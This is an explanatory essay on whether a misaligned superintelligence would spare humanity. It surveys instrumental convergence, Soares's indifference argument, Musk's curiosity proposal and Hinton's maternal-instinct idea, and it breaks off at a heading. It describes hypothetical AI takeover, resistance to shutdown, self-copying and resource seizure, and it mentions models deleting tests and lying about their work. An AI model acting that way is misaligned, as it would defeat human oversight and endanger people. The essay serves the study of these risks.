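# Would a superintelligence spare the people who made it?

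## The question and the case against expecting to be spared

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every task, including planning and invention. Much of the worry about building one is that it might be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers intended. Some researchers think a misaligned superintelligence would take control of the world and kill everyone. Many other people accept that it might seize effectively all power from humans, usually called a takeover, but expect it to leave humanity alive even if nobody had managed to give it human values.

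Some people expect the AI to want humans alive for their own sake, because it would find them interesting, care for them or defer to their wishes. Others expect it to need humans to run power stations and repair machines, and think people might have something to trade. Philosophers call something an agent wants for its own sake a final goal, and call something it wants only as a means to something else an instrumental goal. An AI with the final goal of keeping humans alive has a reason to do so however powerful it becomes, but an AI that keeps humans for their labour has that reason only until it can manage without them. People disagree about how long AI will continue to depend on humans.

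The case against both hopes starts from two claims about goals in general.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The first claim is that a highly intelligent system need not have sensible or kind goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), named this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. That skill can serve any purpose, so a system can have it without wanting company, knowledge or justice. Bostrom imagines one AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that calculates decimals of pi forever. He suspects that engineers would find such goals easier to build in than human ones.

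A superintelligence might recognize that killing people is wrong and still do it. On David Hume's view of motivation, believing that an act is wrong motivates someone only if they also have a relevant desire. Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could still plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to understand them that way. The thesis concerns only which minds are possible and leaves open which ones engineers will produce.

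The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that some of a superintelligence's behaviour is quite predictable, even if it could want nearly anything. Advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", he argued, because those tendencies help with almost any goal. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he traced the consequences of giving an AI a seemingly harmless goal, playing chess.

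A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. According to *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew easily explained this to his friends, while some adult audiences shouted at the idea. The robot also has a reason to break into other machines, because copies of itself running there would play more games. A faster algorithm would improve all its future chess, so it has a reason to rewrite itself and get around any barrier to doing so. It has a reason to protect its goal as well. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that the robot would resist being made to enjoy checkers too, because it would then play less chess. More matter, energy, space and time would help with nearly all of these aims. Nobody programmed the robot to want any of this,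 and the goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts.

The general form of the claim, called instrumental convergence, is that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Bostrom, who gave it that name, dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. An agent can have a reason to do something without feeling an urge to do it, as almost everyone does with filing tax returns. A modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour either. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them, count them, and then keep gathering resources to check its count again, as long as no other action would serve its goal better. Space probes that copy themselves would let it gather even distant resources with little effort, since one successful launch would be enough. Bostrom allows exceptions, including an AI that lacks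 such technology and an AI whose rivals have already taken the available resources.

The same paper also addresses the hope that a superintelligence would spare people because it needs them. While humans are useful to the pi-calculating AI, it has every reason to cooperate with them, and its conduct may look impeccable. Once it expects to calculate more decimals in a world without humans, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal has not changed.

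People often infer more from instrumental convergence than it supports. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are often made together: that power would help with most goals, that intelligent agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last claim implies a catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. An agent would pursue power to the point of catastrophe only if it had no such concerns, or ones too weak to stop it.

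Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis in terms of decision theory and defends part of it. The agent faces a finite set of possible outcomes and gives each a utility between 0 and 1, according to how much it likes that outcome. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws these utilities at random, in a way that favors no outcome over another and rules out no pattern of preferences. A goal is convergent if an agent with random preferences will, more likely than not, have reason to pursue it.

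In a toy case, being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose freely among three others. Each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, so staying on is the better choice with probability 3/4. With *n* outcomes open to an agent that stays on, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99 percent for 99 outcomes. Usually, though, each option opens some outcomes and closes others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options an agent might face. The prediction doesn't extend to pairs that can't be ranked. It is strongest when one option offers something close to absolute power, because an agent with that much power can bring about nearly any outcome it likes. A superintelligence considering a takeover would be in roughly that position. The argument's weakness is that it treats the agent's preferences as randomly drawn. This represents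 an outsider's ignorance of those preferences, but AI training does not choose them at random.

### Soares's argument from indifference

None of this yet explains why humans would have to die. A chess robot that owned the galaxy could presumably leave one small planet alone. Nate Soares addresses this objection in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a short and deliberately basic post. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. The post is about an indifferent AI, meaning a misaligned AI that gives no weight to human survival.

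Living things hold a lot of energy, which is why animals eat them. An AI in a hurry could burn them for fuel. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning all the life on a square metre yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. If that figure is right, the AI would gain only about ten days' worth of sunlight. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that wants as much matter as possible gains a little from any head start.

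An AI could still destroy life on Earth for energy even though space holds vastly more of it and the AI could mine asteroids instead. Much of the nearby energy is in the Sun, and an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors, or took it apart, would freeze the Earth without attacking anyone. The AI could also harvest both the Sun and the living world. If it cared nothing about the inhabitants, its only test would be whether the living world holds more energy than it takes to collect.

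In the comments under the post, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Soares on many points, suggested that people would die from a more familiar cause. An AI that builds up industry as fast as it can will wreck the climate as a by-product. Christiano thinks this matters much more than the collectors around the Sun. It is also easier to picture, because factories already change the climate even though the people who run them don't want them to.

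The remaining reason a superintelligence might not spare people is its own safety. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real competitor. Soares guesses that killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them forever, since they would try to evade the monitoring. A commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to each human would take a negligible share of such a civilisation's resources. That seems right, so the argument depends on the AI being indifferent to people. An indifferent AI has no reason to spend even trivial resources on keeping them alive. If it had any reason to do so, it would matter that the resources needed are so small, which is why critics such as Christiano reply that a tiny amount of concern would be enough.

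Soares answers the objection that humans haven't wiped out cows, despite being far more powerful, by pointing out that the number of horses fell steeply once there were cars. Cows survive in large numbers because nobody can yet rearrange their matter into something more useful, and the remaining horses survive because some people like having them around. Humans might likewise hope that an AI will find them useful or like them. A useful human is safe until the AI can build something that satisfies its preference better than living humans do. A human whom the AI likes is safe if the AI likes humans more than anything it could make from the same atoms.

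The argument covers only what follows if the AI is utterly indifferent to people, and readers keep missing this. When commenters objected that an AI might care about people slightly, Soares answered more than once, with some exasperation, that the post leaves that question aside. Whether the AI would be indifferent needs its own argument.

### Why indifference might be the usual result

Part of that argument is that what people value is hard to write down. Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), uses shopping as an example. A buyer weighs price, safety, looks, reliability, sustainability and much else. Nobody can put a number on elegance, or say whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or one and a half times, and the buyer is unaware of many of the considerations. King Midas forgot about food when he wished for everything he touched to become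 gold. Heylighen also retells a case that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, made up in reply to a proposal to build a superintelligence that maximises human happiness. If the machine measured happiness by counting smiling faces, its best plan would be to fill the universe with microscopic smileys.

Engineers no longer write an AI's goals down in that way. They train the system by repeatedly rewarding good behaviour, but this can still go wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways. In goal misspecification, the reward captures the intention badly, and a more capable AI finds more ways to exploit the gap. In goal misgeneralization, the AI behaves exactly as intended throughout training and testing but has learned a different goal, which shows only later. Training rewards behaviour, so it can't favour one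 of two motives that produce the same behaviour in every training situation.

Researchers have seen small versions of this happen. In an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, which Thorstad recounts, an agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Soares's favorite illustration, which he gave on the podcast Clearer Thinking, comes from human evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugary and fatty foods. Where such foods were scarce, anyone who followed the taste ate healthily. Selection acted on what people ate, so a taste for sugar worked as well as a desire for good nutrition would have. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos. The taste hasn't changed, but the foods that satisfy it best are now unhealthy ones that no forager could have found.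 The mismatch between taste and nutrition was always there, though it did little harm until people had the technology to pursue the taste directly.

An AI could end up in the same position as the foragers. Suppose that training has left it with a liking for signs of human approval, such as thanks and friendly messages. While real people are the only source of these, the AI does best by being helpful, so it looks well-disposed toward them. A superintelligence could build other sources. A machine that produces trillions of thank-you messages might satisfy the liking far better than eight billion people could. The best outcome by the AI's value would then have no people in it, even though that value was only slightly off. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that acting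 nicely 95 percent of the time doesn't make an AI 95 percent nice, and that such an AI needn't give humanity a decent share of the future.

Thorstad thinks the examples prove much less than this. The agent with the keys was a very simple system. A language model is trained on nearly everything people have written about right and wrong, and can explain why hoarding keys isn't the goal. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had used that plan to illustrate a badly specified goal. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. Heylighen goes further, arguing that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models at all, since they absorb human values along with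 human knowledge and get their goals from the user's prompt.

The GPT-4o test is weak evidence because it shows only that the model knows what people value, which everyone agrees a superintelligence would also know. The dispute is over what it would do with that knowledge. A misaligned AI would have good reason to give the same answer, and Thorstad concedes elsewhere in the paper that a system bent on disempowering humans would hardly announce it. Heylighen's point about prompts doesn't settle the dispute either, because the chess robot also got its goal from someone else and still developed subgoals. The rest of the objection is still substantial. Training on human writing is about as far as possible from a random draw of preferences, and none of the cases of misgeneralization that Thorstad reviews comes close to total indifference to human life. Soares's argument depends on that indifference,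 or something very near it. The sugar analogy makes it plausible that an AI's values would diverge from human ones as its powers grow, but it can't show how far they would diverge or whether some regard for living people would remain.

### Who is hopeful

There is no census of opinion on this exact question, but *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) comes fairly close for one influential group. It used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast is a long-running interview series, and many of its guests are AI researchers and technology executives. Of the 209 conclusions the paper found about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Because one host chose the guests, these totals are weak evidence of what experts in general think, and the reasons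 behind the conclusions are more informative.

Few of the optimists argued that a superintelligence would show mercy. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and eight that the danger lies in human misuse of AI, which has no will of its own. Five held that a designed machine would lack the drives that evolution gave to animals, and four that a truly intelligent being would not pursue a single destructive goal, which amounts to denying the orthogonality thesis. The most common pessimistic argument, made by twelve speakers, was essentially the one set out above, that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans. Koçak and colleagues also traced the clashes between optimists and pessimists to their underlying disagreements. About 40 percent of these concerned what causes what and 26 percent concerned forecasts, while 11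 percent concerned values, and hardly anyone defended extinction.

Only a small part of this record concerns hopes that a superintelligence would spare people after escaping its makers' control. One speaker argued that AI would still depend on human infrastructure and would die out if civilisation collapsed. Three speakers thought that advanced AIs would protect or preserve humanity out of curiosity, or would eventually lose interest and leave it in peace.

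## Curiosity: Musk's and Schmidhuber's case that humans are interesting

Elon Musk has done more than anyone to popularise the idea that curiosity would protect humanity. He founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and in an online talk that July he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes his reason, which was that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought the other planets, the moons and the asteroids combined were probably less interesting than people.

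Musk preferred this plan to programming morality into a machine, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that a system that learns exactly what is good also learns what is bad, and that a small error might make it pursue the bad. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found little evidence for this. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and Alexander never saw it flip into praising Hitler. If such flips did happen, a maximally curious AI could flip too, and would then prefer moon rocks to people.

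Musk proposes to build a superintelligence with curiosity as a final goal, and hopes its curiosity will lead it to spare humans even if it has no concern for them. He isn't predicting that every superintelligence will become curious. For his proposal to work, someone must be able to build such an AI, and the AI must then prefer living humans to anything else it could study.

### How Musk's argument changed

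Musk gave a longer version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison. He said xAI's mission is to understand the universe. Understanding the universe requires existing, he argued, so an AI with this mission would want intelligence to last and spread. As a "corollary", it would also want humanity to continue, because a curious mind would want to know where humanity is going. Musk said he loves Mars but finds it "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks.

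By then Musk had given up on human control of AI. He expected AI to exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and human intelligence eventually to make up less than 1 percent of the total. He thought it would be foolish to assume that people could control such an AI. Human survival had also become less central to his thinking. In 2023 he valued curiosity as a way to keep people safe, but in 2026 he said "the important thing is consciousness" and that he wants to ensure humans are "along for the ride". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded that Musk would still prefer people to survive but is "not all that torn up about it". That is a little unkind, since Musk called himself very pro-human in the same answer. But a future with many intelligent machines and no people would achieve most of what Musk says he wants,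 so human survival depends on the corollary alone.

Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe too, and aren't expanding the range of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. In a 2018 interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he had used the same comparison as a warning, saying that when one primate became much smarter than the others, it pushed them into "a very small habitat".

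Musk later returned to the chimpanzee comparison in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026. He said that an AI might have no more interest in ruling people than people have in managing the chimpanzees of a forest. But a curious AI might want to see humanity develop and settle several planets, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技, in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026).

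On a podcast from the magazine Tablet that December, Musk gave a different reason for keeping humans. He argued that they are civilisation's best safety net because they have already proved themselves on Earth, while nobody has shown that a digital superintelligence is reliable. This would protect people only until the AI has better backups of its own. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026), also reports his guess that aliens may never have visited because they think humanity too primitive, just as travellers might see an island of chimpanzees and sail past.

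That guess seems inconsistent with the rest of his argument. If advanced aliens wouldn't stop for humanity, it is hard to see why an advanced AI would find it fascinating. Perhaps the aliens have seen many civilisations like ours, whereas an AI that has never left the solar system knows of only one. Rarity may be the best reason for an AI to take an interest in humanity, but this is a different argument from the claim that humans are more interesting than rocks.

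### Schmidhuber's measure of interest

Musk doesn't say what makes one thing more interesting than another. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who began designing curious learning machines around 1990, has a definition. He also held a more limited version of Musk's hope before Musk did. He says some AIs will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but he expects most to be more interested in space, which has far more energy and material than Earth.

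His definition, set out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), starts from the fact that understanding something lets you describe it more briefly. A video of a hundred falling apples takes a great many bits to store frame by frame. A learner that works out how gravity acts can store where each apple started and calculate the rest. Schmidhuber's learner keeps a record *h* of everything it has observed, along with a compressor, a program that uses regularities in the record to store it in fewer bits. Write *C*(*p*, *h*) for the number of bits that compressor *p* needs. When the learner improves its compressor from *p*(old) to *p*(new), its reward is

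*C*(*p*(old), *h*) − *C*(*p*(new), *h*),

which is the number of bits it has saved. Both terms use the same record, so piling up more data earns nothing by itself.

Suppose the record is 1,000,000 bits long. The learner finds a pattern that shrinks it to 600,000 bits and gets a reward of 400,000. It then finds a subtler pattern that shrinks the record to 580,000 bits and gets another 20,000. However long it keeps looking, its total reward from this record stays at 420,000 unless it finds a still shorter description.

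Schmidhuber points out that a dark room and a screen of random static are both boring on this measure. The learner can compress what it sees in the dark room almost completely and at once, while no compressor will ever shorten the static. The learner is interested in whatever it doesn't yet understand but can come to understand. This gives Musk's remark about rocks a definite meaning, since a learner would presumably learn the main patterns in a field of boulders long before it learned those in a city, with its languages, prices, quarrels and fashions.

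The measure depends on the learner as much as on the thing it studies, so a city that fascinates one learner may bore a better one. The formula doesn't include the welfare of the people observed, or even whether they are still alive. A learner can keep improving its compression of old observations after their subjects have died, as palaeontologists do with dinosaurs. If it kills its subjects, it loses any further observations of them.

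Those further observations may bring the learner no reward. Suppose people supply another 1,000,000 bits, and the learner's existing compressor shrinks them as well as it shrank the first million. The reward for the new bits is again 0. Continued human life has value to such a learner only as long as people show it patterns it has missed so far.

### Investigating without being curious

Many people who share Musk's hope think any intelligent mind must be curious, so there is no need to build curiosity in. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the online supplement to their book. They agree that any capable AI will investigate things, since it can't plan well in a world it doesn't understand. Humans and other animals investigate because they feel curious. A different mind could do so without that feeling, by estimating how useful a piece of information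 is likely to be and weighing that against the time and resources needed to get it.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an odd-looking patch of ground, which a curious person might dig up for no particular reason and find treasure. An AI could instead decide whether to dig by comparing the expected value with the cost. If digging costs 1 and the treasure would be worth 500, a 1 percent chance of treasure makes the dig worth 5 on average, for a net gain of 4. At a 0.1 percent chance, the dig is worth only 0.5, so the AI leaves the ground alone. An AI can also learn from experience which oddities tend to be worth investigating, and can investigate some just in case, without enjoying it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would see no more reason to give itself a feeling of curiosity than a chess grandmaster sees to become sentimental about pawns.

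This seems right, and it refutes the idea that intelligence brings curiosity with it as a final goal. It is a much weaker objection to Musk's proposal, because he wants to build curiosity in on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might well replace it with the more efficient calculation. But they agree with Omohundro that an AI would resist having its goals changed, so one that wanted discoveries for their own sake would refuse to start pursuing only useful ones. They also accept that language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. Training that rewards exploration might leave a model with a taste for exploring, much as scarcity left people with a taste for sugar.

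An AI that investigates only as a means to other goals would still have some reason to study people. Studying them might help it predict how humans would resist it, or what other civilisations in the galaxy might be like. It would stop once the answers were no longer worth the effort.

### How long the interest would last

Schmidhuber's limit applies even to an AI that is curious for curiosity's sake. Alexander makes the same point by noting that scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before drowning.

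Decision theorists study a simplified version of the problem, in which someone faces a row of levers that pay out different amounts and has too little time to try them all. The best strategy is to explore for a while and then keep pulling the best lever found so far. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that loves cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to use. In its first million years, it might use up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe once. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, knowing but not caring that a human would be bored.

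The cheesecake lover explores only to improve its cheesecake, so it doesn't show how an AI that loves discovery itself would behave. Such an AI would keep exploring, but not necessarily the same subject. In Schmidhuber's terms, it would explore whichever subject was saving it the most bits.

A defender of Musk can reply that humanity keeps changing. People invent new sciences, start religions and change their minds about how to live, and they would presumably respond in surprising ways to sharing a world with a superintelligence. Biologists have studied fruit flies for more than a century and haven't finished. Extinction is also irreversible, so an AI that wasn't sure it had learned everything worth learning from people would have a reason to keep them. If keeping them took very few resources, a small chance of a later discovery would be enough.

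How reassuring this is depends on how long the AI would stay interested in humans. A million years would be ample for anyone alive today, though it would be a tiny part of the time available to a superintelligence. But there is no particular reason to expect its interest to last that long, since a mind that could read everything people have ever written and watch everyone at once might lose interest much sooner. That would remove the AI's motive to spare people without giving it a motive to kill them, leaving it as indifferent as the one Soares describes.

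### Substitutes and experiments

People also have to be more interesting than whatever the AI could put in their place. Patel asked Musk whether humans are the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks. Patel said they are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into.

The main objection in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, is that a superintelligence that wanted fascinating minds could build them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if, out of all the minds it could build, the ones it found most fascinating were those that happened to evolve on Earth. Alexander isn't sure whether intelligent lizard-people would be more interesting than humans, but he expects they would start to look appealing to a superintelligence that had spent a thousand years studying human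 flourishing.

Musk told Patel that robots are all alike, so killing everyone would yield only a minuscule increase in the number of identical machines, and the AI would lose "the information associated with humanity". Mowshowitz replied that an AI which wanted variety could make its machines different from one another. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Musk, because an AI that likes variety can have a million kinds of robot and humans as well. Patel went on to suggest this, with the people on Earth and the robots in other star systems. If the AI learns a lot from each new kind of thing at first and less later, then the first human society is worth more to it than another star system full of machines it already understands. The argument is strongest if keeping people takes very few resources and the AI can't learn the same things from anything else.

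Even then, curiosity protects only a sample of humanity. An AI that had learned what it could from eight billion people might find a few thousand enough, and they wouldn't have to be free or happy. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this seldom works out well for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happened. Shin was reminded of "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 story in which a computer kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures forever.

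A caged chimpanzee doesn't reveal much about how chimpanzees hunt, form alliances or raise their young, and primatologists have learned a great deal by watching them in forests. An AI that wanted to know how human civilisation develops would have a similar reason to leave some of it alone. But there were enough chimpanzees for researchers to study them in both forests and laboratories, and eight billion people would be enough for an AI to do the same.

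In the Tablet interview, Musk suggested that an AI could have the goal of maximising the total freedom of action of all humanity, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). This would deal with the problem directly, because an AI that really had that goal would object to tanks. But people would then be protected by a human value that someone had successfully given the AI, rather than by its curiosity.

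### Could a simulation replace people?

Simulations might be the substitute for living people that takes the fewest resources. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals as unnecessary and inconvenient, and run many rough simulations from the scans to learn the general principles of intelligent life. For some questions, the simulated people needn't be more detailed than the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who are little more than bundles of preferences about traffic.

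The case against this is that real people run on very little energy. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain in real time, at the level of individual neurons firing, would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ and draws 700 watts. One simulated person would therefore need a thousand such chips and 700 kilowatts, while a living brain uses about 20 watts. Simulating eight billion people would take 5,600 terawatts, nearly 300 times the rate at which the whole world now uses energy. An AI confined to Earth with similar hardware would do far better to observe living people than to simulate them.

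The comparison changes once the AI has the Sun. The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the simulation would need only about one part in 70 billion. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, some 30 times what the simulation would use. An AI that wanted to save energy would therefore do better to simulate everyone on Earth with 2022 chips than to leave the planet its sunlight. But if the AI needed to simulate the electrical behaviour inside each neuron, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate rises to 10²², and the simulation would use about 300 times as much power as the sunlight provides. Better chips would bring that figure back down. The energy needed to simulate people therefore gives them some protection early on, but nobody can say how much it would give them later.

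A better reason to keep the original humans is that a simulation would show only what they might do. An AI that wanted to know what they will actually do would have to let them live, because a simulation could reproduce their future only if it had the exact state of every brain and everything that acts on it. Small errors would grow, as they do in weather forecasts. An argument between two simulated politicians might go slightly differently, and a century later the simulated world would have different countries.

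Musk's curious AI seems to want to know what actually happens to humanity, since he keeps saying that it would like to see how humanity develops. Alexander's curious AI wants general principles, and one possible history is about as good as another for finding them. Schmidhuber's formula is closer to Alexander's version, because it rewards the learner for finding patterns and gives no extra reward when the patterns come from a history that really happened.

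Real people still have some value even on that measure. To build a simulation that uses little compute but behaves like a human society, the AI must know which details it can leave out, which requires understanding people rather well. Until then, it can't fully trust its simulations and has to check them against real people. Afterwards, it can do without real people, but it also has less left to learn from them or from the simulations. Humanity would therefore be irreplaceable as data for roughly as long as the AI didn't understand it, which brings the argument back to Schmidhuber's limit.

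An AI could preserve information about people without keeping anyone alive. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that valued its own history might keep human brains in something like amber, or a digital file recording how everyone's atoms were arranged. In the most plausible story they know in which humans live on after a takeover, the AI's probes meet aliens who buy a copy of the file and run the people in it for their own purposes. Even then, it would be debatable whether everyone had died.

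### Building the drive

Even if some form of curiosity would be safe, Alexander doesn't think anybody can put it into a machine, again because of goal misgeneralization. An AI rewarded for acting curious might dig up lost Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune, and its makers still wouldn't know what it was curious about. If it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system, it might eventually prefer a solar system with no atoms, because then it could be completely certain. If it cared only about things that already exist, it might forbid people to have children, because new people would complicate matters. If it measured interest by complexity, it might replace people with random noise, which is more complex than they are.

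Schmidhuber's formula does better than these imagined drives, because it gives no reward for noise or for an empty solar system. Having such a formula is a real advantage, since most human values don't come with one. But small differences between formulas matter a great deal. Many curious programs use a simpler rule, which rewards the learner whenever it fails to predict what it sees next. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues put such a learner in a maze with a television and gave it a remote control to change the channel. The channels were unpredictable, so every switch brought a reward, and the learner got much slower at finding its way through the maze.

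A superintelligence rewarded for compression progress would lose interest in that television, but it could design artificial worlds full of hidden rules, each a little harder than the last, so that there was always something new within its reach. Such worlds might appeal to it as Oreos appeal to humans, who evolved to like sugar. Human history was not designed to hold a superintelligence's interest, so it would probably be less rewarding to study.

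Musk's company, xAI, shows little sign of training an AI to be curious in either sense. Patel pointed out in the interview that most of the computing power in training now goes into getting models to solve problems, with an automatic check on whether they succeeded. Models can cheat on such checks, for instance by deleting the test. Musk answered that reality is the best check, because a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel replied that an AI could be right about the rocket and still lie to people about what it had done. He had already noted that some physicists made real discoveries while serving the Nazis or the Soviet Union. Being honest with oneself about physics evidently doesn't make a person kind, and Musk gave no reason to expect otherwise of Grok, xAI's model.

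Musk did say that xAI was working on tools to trace a model's mistake or attempted deception back through its training, down to single neurons if necessary. If such tools worked well enough, engineers could check which sort of curiosity they had produced. They could also check for kindness or obedience, so the tools are not a reason to prefer Musk's plan over any other.

Musk admits that none of this is certain, and says only that trying is better than not trying. In July 2026, the editor of The Economist asked him whether he still put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He didn't dispute the figure, according to 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview. He said he would board a rocket with the same chance of blowing up. A year earlier, he had said that AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it wasn't, as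 Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

But trying isn't obviously better if the near misses are unusually bad. An AI that ends up slightly wrong about which molecules to collect will ignore people or kill them. One that ends up slightly wrong about how to be curious about people may keep them alive for study, and Alexander fears being vivisected. He would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be maximally curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas an AI built to be curious from the start would have no reason to listen. This assumes that engineers can make a superintelligence obedient, which is also an unsolved problem. Alexander is still right that companies are already practising making AI obedient, because customers pay for that and nobody pays for an assistant that follows its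 own curiosity instead.

### Apes and wild nature

Humans are the only real example of a much more intelligent species deciding what to do with less intelligent ones. Musk is right that people could exterminate chimpanzees and haven't. Estimates usually put the wild chimpanzee population between 170,000 and 300,000, compared with more than eight billion humans. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the standard list of threatened species, classes every species of great ape except humans as endangered or critically endangered. The WWF's *Living Planet Report* for 2024 found that the wild vertebrate populations it tracks had shrunk by an average of 73 percent between 1970 and 2020. That figure averages trends across populations, and doesn't mean that 73 percent of all animals have gone, but it still suggests that animals fare badly alongside a more intelligent species.

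Hardly anybody wanted the apes to die. People cleared the apes' habitat because they wanted farmland, timber and roads. This is the kind of death by side effect that Christiano described, and it happened even though many people love apes.

Conservation does sometimes succeed. The mountain gorilla population passed a thousand in 2018, after decades of intensive protection by rangers and vets, and protecting the gorillas costs the world economy next to nothing. Humans also still need land, while a superintelligence could get most of what it wanted from space. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a third page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, grants that conservation may lose out to other goals so often only because human technology is limited, and that people with better technology might be able to protect other species and still get the other things they want.

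It objects to the sort of care that conservation involves. People preserve nature selectively, according to their other values. They fight for pandas but let the giant earwig die out, and many would be glad to see the end of malaria mosquitoes. If they could, they might well alter the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living animals, so that it caused less pain. An AI with a similar urge might look at humans as humans look at the screwworm, and breed a new kind of person with loneliness or music removed.

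Curiosity has a mixed record with chimpanzees. It led some scientists to watch them in the forest and others to use them in laboratories for decades. The US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting biomedical research on chimpanzees in 2015, after an expert review had found most of it unnecessary, partly because other methods could replace it. Being replaceable helped the chimpanzees because people wanted them to have a decent life afterwards and sent them to sanctuaries. A curious AI that had finished studying humanity, or had found something better to study, would not want a decent life for humans unless someone had given it that wish.

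## Care and deference: Hinton's maternal AI and the off-switch game

Geoffrey Hinton thinks engineers should try to give a superintelligence something like maternal instincts. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and has spent much of his time since leaving Google in 2023 warning people about it. He made the proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, where he said the only model people have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Fortune, 2025). He added that if AI isn't going to parent him, it's going to replace him.

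In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton says that leaders of the big technology companies picture themselves as the boss and the AI as a brilliant assistant who makes everything work while they take the credit. He thinks this is hopeless once the assistant is much smarter than the boss. He prefers a mother partly because "you can't fire your mother", as quoted in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026).

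He told Zhao that he had held this view for only a few months and that everyone in the field is guessing. He has kept repeating the view. At a summit in New York in spring 2026, it set off a dispute with cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of being or just a prediction tool, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

### What Hinton expects by default

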